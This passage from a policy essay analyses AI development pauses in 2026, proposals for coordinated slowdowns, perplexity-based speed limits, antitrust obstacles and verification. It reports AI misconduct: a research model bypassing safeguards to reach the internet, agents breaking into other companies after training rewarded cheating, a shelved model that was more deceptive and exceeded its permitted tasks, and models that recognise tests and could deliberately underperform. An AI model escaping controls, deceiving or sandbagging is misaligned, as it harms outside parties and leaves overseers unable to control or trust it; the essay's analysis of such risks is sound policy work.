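A short pause also differs from an exit because it gives rivals less time to take up the absent company's work. The estimate of s, the share of risk removed, depended heavily on how much of that work they would take up. They could take up all of it after a permanent exit, but in six weeks no rival can build a data centre or absorb hundreds of researchers. If rivals replace a tenth of the paused work and their work is 1.5 times as dangerous, the pause removes 85% of the risk that the company's own systems would have created in that time. Anthropic's June argument leaves out this benefit, which exists whoever leads, because a company can't lose control of a new model during a month when it isn't training or testing it.

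Opinions differ on whether a lone pause would start the wider deliberation. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign of danger and might have spurred others to act. In February 2026, Karnofsky thought instead that a company that paused alone would look deluded and alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He added that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that gives up its lead weakens its case. He didn't rule out a lone pause in other circumstances.

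Circumstances had changed by September. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had no effect on who led the race, but it seems to have helped persuade the heads of four companies to endorse slower progress. If the most valuable AI company had stopped its own work, the public would very likely have paid attention. A pause would be less convincing than a resignation in one respect, because critics could suspect the company of hiding technical trouble, though an outside evaluator could check for that.

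### The delays of 2026

| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Other development | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of existing models | A research model had got onto the internet |
| OpenAI, October | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on its successor | Poor results in alignment tests |
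| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Sales of existing models and other research | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | Capability research with older models | A first step towards a speed limit |

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving its own models. It announced the August pause on the 18th, about a month after disclosing that its agents had broken into other companies. The September pause was broader. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access. OpenAI says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company therefore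 used the 11 days at least partly to fix what had failed.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. Shelving it is close to what a capability-triggered promise is supposed to achieve, and no government required it. But because the model already existed, the decision protected only people outside the company.

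The two training pauses together lasted about 25 days. OpenAI has acknowledged that they hurt its competitive position, but it ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index both in late October and in mid-November.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei explained that no incident had prompted the decision and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. These employees had been working to advance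 the frontier, so their transfer may slow the company more than the postponed start.

Anthropic also faced outside pressure. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, issued the day before the company's stock offering. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it. The Center for AI Safety, which employs Hiscott and Hendrycks, organised the statement. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after the statement appeared, but may have decided on it beforehand.

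Accounts differ on whether Anthropic paused anything besides pretraining. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), published by CNN, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei's passage on the delay mentions only pretraining, and Rojas reports that the current models remain available.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. After pretraining a model, a developer normally spends time on reinforcement learning before it starts the next one, so Anthropic could have presented an ordinary gap as a sacrifice. This is somewhat plausible because Anthropic already had a stronger, unreleased model in November. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. METR's team inside the company might be able to settle the question if Anthropic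 showed it the original training schedule.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. When he announced the delay, Amodei did not specify the standard that the company's security and alignment must meet, so outsiders can't tell whether a January start means that Anthropic has met its standard or has decided to stop waiting.

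The 14-day wait doesn't cover safety research. Amodei recommends that a law require 60 to 90 days, and Reuters attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to the pressure on the company to keep pace. Amodei wrote that Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time. Two weeks is a small concession, but unlike a delay in selling a model, it directly concerns recursive self-improvement.

### How much time the delays buy

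The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated the effect of Anthropic's measures with a computer model. Its estimates use two milestones. One is an AI that is as good at AI research as the best people and could fully automate it. The other is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
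|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, little more than 5% of the delay. Lifland's group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group assumes that Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so when pretraining starts, the company can use better methods than it would have had in November and makes up most of the lost time.

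The 14-day wait works better because it interrupts the feedback loop each time a new model could begin improving the next, and these interruptions add up. In these estimates, each day of waiting per model delays the automation of research by roughly one day and the automation of white-collar work by nearly two.

These figures are very uncertain. They are medians of wide distributions, and the delays are much shorter or longer in many of the futures the model produces. The group generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model. Under a real rule, a developer could avoid the wait by arguing that an improvement was too minor to count. And if Anthropic alone waits, the delay for the world ends when a rival reaches the milestone.

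Lifland nevertheless describes the 14-day wait as non-negligible and as useful practice for longer ones. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. By that standard, a delay is valuable for more than the time it adds. A company that has practised waiting knows which experiments it must stop, how staff try to get around the rule and what it loses by waiting. That knowledge would help whoever had to design a law.

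### Can anyone slow down alone?

A company can slow down alone, at least to a small extent. OpenAI stopped its most important training for 11 days and cancelled a release, and Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks. Neither first obtained a promise from the other or from Google DeepMind, xAI or any Chinese developer. David Sacks had dared them to slow down without waiting for the government.

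A weaker version of the claim still stands: no company can slow down alone for long enough to make a large difference. All the delays lasted less than three months, which is roughly how long an American developer could stand still before it should expect a domestic rival to pass it. Most of each company's research continued during them. Nothing in 2026 suggests that one company could wait the many years that Lifland considers necessary and remain at the frontier.

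The companies also did not slow down entirely alone. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, had already lost several weeks to its own pauses when Anthropic announced its delay. Each may have found it easier to slow down because the other was in trouble or under similar pressure.

Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like the RSP. The pretraining delay is consistent with that prediction, because no promise required it. Anthropic promised for more than two years to pause if its safeguards fell short and never paused under that promise. Nine months after dropping it, the company postponed a model because it judged its security and alignment inadequate, as it had made clear in version 3.1 it was free to do. Rivals can see from a voluntary delay what Anthropic chose this time, but they can't be sure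 it will choose the same next time. In a trust game, they would need that assurance to wait too.

January will be a better test than anything the companies did in 2026. By then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have new models, and Anthropic's shareholders will want one too. If Anthropic still extends the delay because its security and alignment work is unfinished, it will be risking its place at the frontier, which neither company has clearly done so far.

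## Slowing down together: the proposals and the obstacles

Anthropic and OpenAI both want a slowdown that binds every frontier developer, and both continue to build stronger models while they wait for one. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to join a verified pause was striking because, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a market leader said it was ready to stop developing its most lucrative products.

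Racing in the meantime doesn't contradict an offer to slow down together. A fishing crew can want a quota and keep fishing until there is one, because if it stays in port the other boats will take its share of a shrinking stock. But a crew that secretly hopes there will never be a quota also keeps fishing, so an observer can't tell from the racing alone whether the offer is sincere.

### What separates an offer from an excuse

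An offer to pause needs a condition that people could recognise once it was met. Anthropic wants several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms, with each able to check that the others have stopped. It also says a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic hasn't specified these itself, so nobody could show today that its condition has been met. The condition is also hard to meet. If the countries must include China, a Chinese refusal would free every American company from having to pause. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the same problem. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years after it opened for signature some of them still haven't.

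Conditional promises can also fail to produce a pause. If Anthropic promises to pause when OpenAI does, and OpenAI promises the same, both can keep racing forever without breaking their word. Someone has to set a date, or collect signed promises that all take effect once the last one arrives. Some American states have taken the second approach in their plan to elect the president by national popular vote. Each passed a law that takes effect only once states with a majority of the electoral votes have joined.

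A sincere company also gives something up to bring the condition about. Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company, which gives rivals some reason to believe it would keep an agreement, though it then redacted much of what the staff found. OpenAI published internal measurements of its training progress in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as admitting that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Both companies have therefore done more than a company looking for an excuse would, but neither has made an offer specific enough for others to hold it to.

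### Proposals to stop

The most restrictive proposals would stop development. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition.

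Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute filled that gap a month later with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Members would register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, monitor how its owners use it, and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence.

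In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a narrower pause. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. In the mildest of four versions, each developer decides whether to pause, under public pressure to do so. In the other three, developers sign an agreement to pause, they all hire the same auditor, or the law requires the tests and pauses.

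| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | What starts or ends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Work on models that fail a test, and on similar ones | The public, the developers, an auditor or the law | Starts with a failed test, ends at a safety threshold |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All development of superintelligence | Not specified | Ends with scientific consensus and public support |
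| Draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Ends when development can proceed safely |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Release of untested models | A standards body, voluntary at first | Applies before each release |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | The speed of progress | A federal agency | Starts with each more capable model |
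| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | How far AI may exceed people | Not specified | Each limit ends when developers show adequate safeguards |

Only the statement and the draft treaty put the burden of proof on developers for advanced AI as a whole, as the precautionary default does. Under either, developers would have to wait as long as the evidence was inconclusive.

### Proposals to slow down

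"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July, says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and the start-up Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

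The letter sets no limit, so people with very different estimates of the danger could sign it. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of agreement on any particular slowdown. But the letter calls for tools that the more ambitious proposals lack, above all an agreed measure of progress and a way to check that everyone respects a limit.

Hassabis wants a standards body that would develop tests for AI risks and run them on new models before a broad release. Such a body would not have prevented the worst incidents of 2026, which happened before release, but its testing experience could later help enforce a limit on the pace of AI development.

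Amodei set out three steps in September, which need not happen in order. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he added five principles for legislation, which Lifland quotes at length:

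- Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model may not help to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days, and an agency can lengthen this wait substantially.
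- The pace of the whole frontier depends on safety. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three principles would slow a company only when someone found a problem, while the waiting period would apply to every major advance, because Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum that begins with mundane uses, such as having AI write code to filter data. A wait gives people time to examine a model before the company uses it to build the next one, without anyone having to decide where on the spectrum the danger begins.

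In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman instead propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody decides these things, a company could endorse the proposal without changing what it does.

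### How to measure a speed limit

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss.

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options.

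Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier. Developers would promise not to go below a given perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One advantage of perplexity is that it is a single number. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has also held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can calculate it before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit could stop a model before anyone trains it to act as an agent.

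But a limit on perplexity does not suit Altman and Brockman's aim of comparing AI with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models of the GPT-3 generation predicted text better than people. AI passed people on this measure years ago, so such a limit can't directly express how far AI has exceeded them at anything else.

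Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures from Kaplan's post, with capability on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
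| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference. Mowshowitz likewise reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so such a limit would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The limit would matter more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

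Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning. This is a serious problem, because developers might do more of the kind of training that has already gone wrong. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in partly to training that had rewarded elaborate cheating.

Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives every word with a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite and it complies with any limit on how low loss can go. Auditors would spot that trick, but a company could also change how it divides text into tokens, or train for something other than predicting the next token, and it might be unclear whether this counted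 as cheating. Companies would have to open their training code and data to inspectors.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused behind a limit. A company might spend a year improving its training methods without being allowed to apply them to a larger model. If the limit then lapsed, or a thief sold the methods to a rival, much of the year's progress could arrive at once. Other ways of slowing down have the same weakness. A company that moves its chips from capability research to safety can move them back, and a model barred from research use for 90 days can be used for research once that period ends.

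They nevertheless support the proposal, because it would delay progress and the industry could improve the standard later. They think the delay might be short, because today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

Kaplan would rather combine three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the danger, but each is harder to trust. Models increasingly recognise tests and could deliberately do badly to stay under a limit. METR's experience at Anthropic shows how uncertain estimates of research speed are, even with deep access. Perplexity and Kaplan's measures fail in different ways, so using them together makes more sense than choosing one. Kaplan has offered to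 collaborate on shared measures.

The AI Futures Project, to which Larsen and Lifland belong, prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a company's argument that its model is safe. But counting operations per training run has become less useful. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer.

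### Pause first, or pace

Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree on much but disagree about whether anybody should stop. Lifland supports the first three of Amodei's principles and is "excited" about waiting periods.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group would resume research only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever happened. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

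Much of the dispute is about whether safety research needs the many years that Lifland expects or the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both periods are longer than most estimates of the American lead, so democratic countries can't safely slow down for that long on their own. Amodei's plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or export controls that lengthen the lead. The controls may do this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

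They also disagree about how a pause would affect the talks. Lifland's group sees it as a signal, while Amodei thinks it risks letting an authoritarian state build AI first. Nobody has good evidence for the real probabilities, but suppose for illustration that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a deal and 5% with one, and that a three-month pause raises the chance of a deal from 10% to 20%. If the pause has no other effect, it lowers the total risk from 18.5% to 17%. It still reduces the total risk if the lost lead adds less than about two percentage points to the risk when the talks fail. Someone who thinks that losing three months of lead would add more risk than this, or that a pause would barely affect Beijing, would have reason to side with Amodei.

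The claim that a joint pause is infeasible is the weaker half of Amodei's objection. A pause would need much the same inspectors and legal permission as joint pacing, and inspectors may find it easier to see that a training run has stopped than to judge whether it is going at the permitted speed. But companies would lose more from a pause, so they would have a stronger reason to cheat or refuse.

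In a pessimistic scenario, pacing only postpones the disaster unless someone has the power and the will to halt development. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and under his principles a government could block training. But his plan lacks a default rule that prohibits the most dangerous step until there is enough evidence to judge its safety.

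### Why one might refuse any slowdown

The best argument against slowing down applies even if the danger is real. A slowdown is sure to have drawbacks, but it works only if nearly everyone capable of causing a catastrophe joins. If the careful developers slow down and the others don't, the others catch up. Anthropic accepts that this "could leave everyone less safe". In an essay about 2028, it also argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power and should "avoid squandering" it.

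The strongest Chinese models often have open weights. If American companies wait six months, the best AI in the world might be a model that anyone can modify and nobody can withdraw. The delay would also hurt defenders, who use the strongest models to find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. OpenAI lists cyber defence among its reasons to keep building. To enforce a lasting global limit, governments would have to monitor what people compute, a power they might abuse and would probably be slow to give up. OpenAI also writes that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and an agreement among the leading companies could undermine that competition.

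This is a strong argument against a long slowdown by the United States alone. It is weaker against a wait shorter than the American lead, and very weak against a verified agreement that includes China. It also assumes that whoever leads will control the result. If the leader can't, as OpenAI couldn't control its agents in July, it matters much less who is ahead. The point about defence is a better reason to give defenders early access to existing models than to hurry to build the next one.

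### Competitors may not be allowed to agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and Felstead gives agreements to limit output as a standard example. On its face, a joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

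The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Of the versions in *Coordinated Pausing*, purely voluntary pauses raise little concern because they involve no agreement. A signed agreement carries the most risk. A shared auditor is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Commitment, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

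A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh benefits against harms. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI differently because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

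*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the first suit, which chatbot subscribers filed against the four companies on 18 September, six days after the companies' leaders endorsed slower progress. The subscribers allege that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement. They will probably need more than the statements, since the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone doesn't establish a conspiracy.

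Still, it can be legally risky for a company to announce that it will slow down if its rivals do. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive told analysts on what terms it would end a price war with its only rival. Pachocki's proposal may be legally safer because, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the limits individually. But a limit that each company can drop at will gives its rivals little assurance, so the law discourages the mutual commitments that would make it safer for a company to wait.

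Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already considering new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that it should cover pauses. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Antitrust law is the only one of the three obstacles that Congress could remove by itself.

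### How anyone would check

Inspectors would have to establish that a company's declared work stays within the limit and that the company is doing no undeclared work. Embedded evaluators are mainly a way to check the declared work. Amodei wants them to verify safety practices, report incidents and assess both the finished models and how they are trained. He calls this the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor, among other things, how the company divides its computing power, which an inspector would need to know to enforce the cap that Lifland's group prefers.

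Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But a bank can't choose its supervisors or decide what they may publish, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and OpenAI has restricted what Apollo Research may publish. Access also achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified serious problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Amodei's proposed legislation would address both weaknesses by making evaluators compulsory and letting a government agency block a model.

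Undeclared work is harder to detect, especially abroad. The draft treaty relies on tracking chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and few companies can make the most advanced processors. Governments could register the chips, inspect the data centres and check what the machines are doing. This would work best while frontier training needs enormous clusters. As methods improve, smaller clusters can do the same job, so the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to keep falling. Inspectors also can't count copies of an algorithm the way they count warheads. Verification will probably be imperfect, but models of a race suggest that an agreed slowdown can survive some delay in detecting cheating if both sides consider the danger great enough.

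### Washington and Beijing

The American government has not asked anyone to slow down. Technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make its terms binding.

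Altman has tried to build on the accord by arguing that shared limits on perplexity would further its goals. President Trump seems unlikely to make such limits compulsory. *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's bad elements need careful management but that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation".

His administration has nevertheless shown that it can stop a model. In the summer, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, Nolan reports. The government acted with few published rules, which is a poor basis for a lasting agreement, but its actions suggest that feasibility depends largely on what the president wants.

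Congress may become more willing to act in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders want a bill that addresses public anxiety about AI. Trump could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so any law that slows development before 2029 probably needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

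Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills on chips, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) reports that, as of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act could support both export controls and an agreement with China. As introduced in 2025, it would require exported AI chips to carry a means of confirming their location, which inspectors would also need under a treaty.

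Otherwise, efforts to preserve the American lead make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. China would have to accept a limit while it is behind and the United States is trying to keep it there, so it would have reason to suspect that the talks are also meant to preserve that lead. The United States could offer to relax its export controls in return for verified restraint, but it would then give up the advantage that makes its own slowdown safer if the agreement fails.

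Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* also criticises Amodei's emphasis on democratic countries. The institute argues that if the danger is as great as he says, governance can't be limited to one coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification that draws on decades of arms control between hostile states, and it would give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central role in setting standards. A process that includes every country would have more legitimacy, but it would probably take years. The United States and China could move faster by themselves, and they own most of the computing power a treaty would have to cover.

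Around the Chinese leader's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments might next find it easier to agree that AI must not build its own successors unsupervised than to agree on which of them may lead in AI, since neither gains from a system it can't control. But each would need inspectors inside the other's laboratories to check that the promise was being kept.
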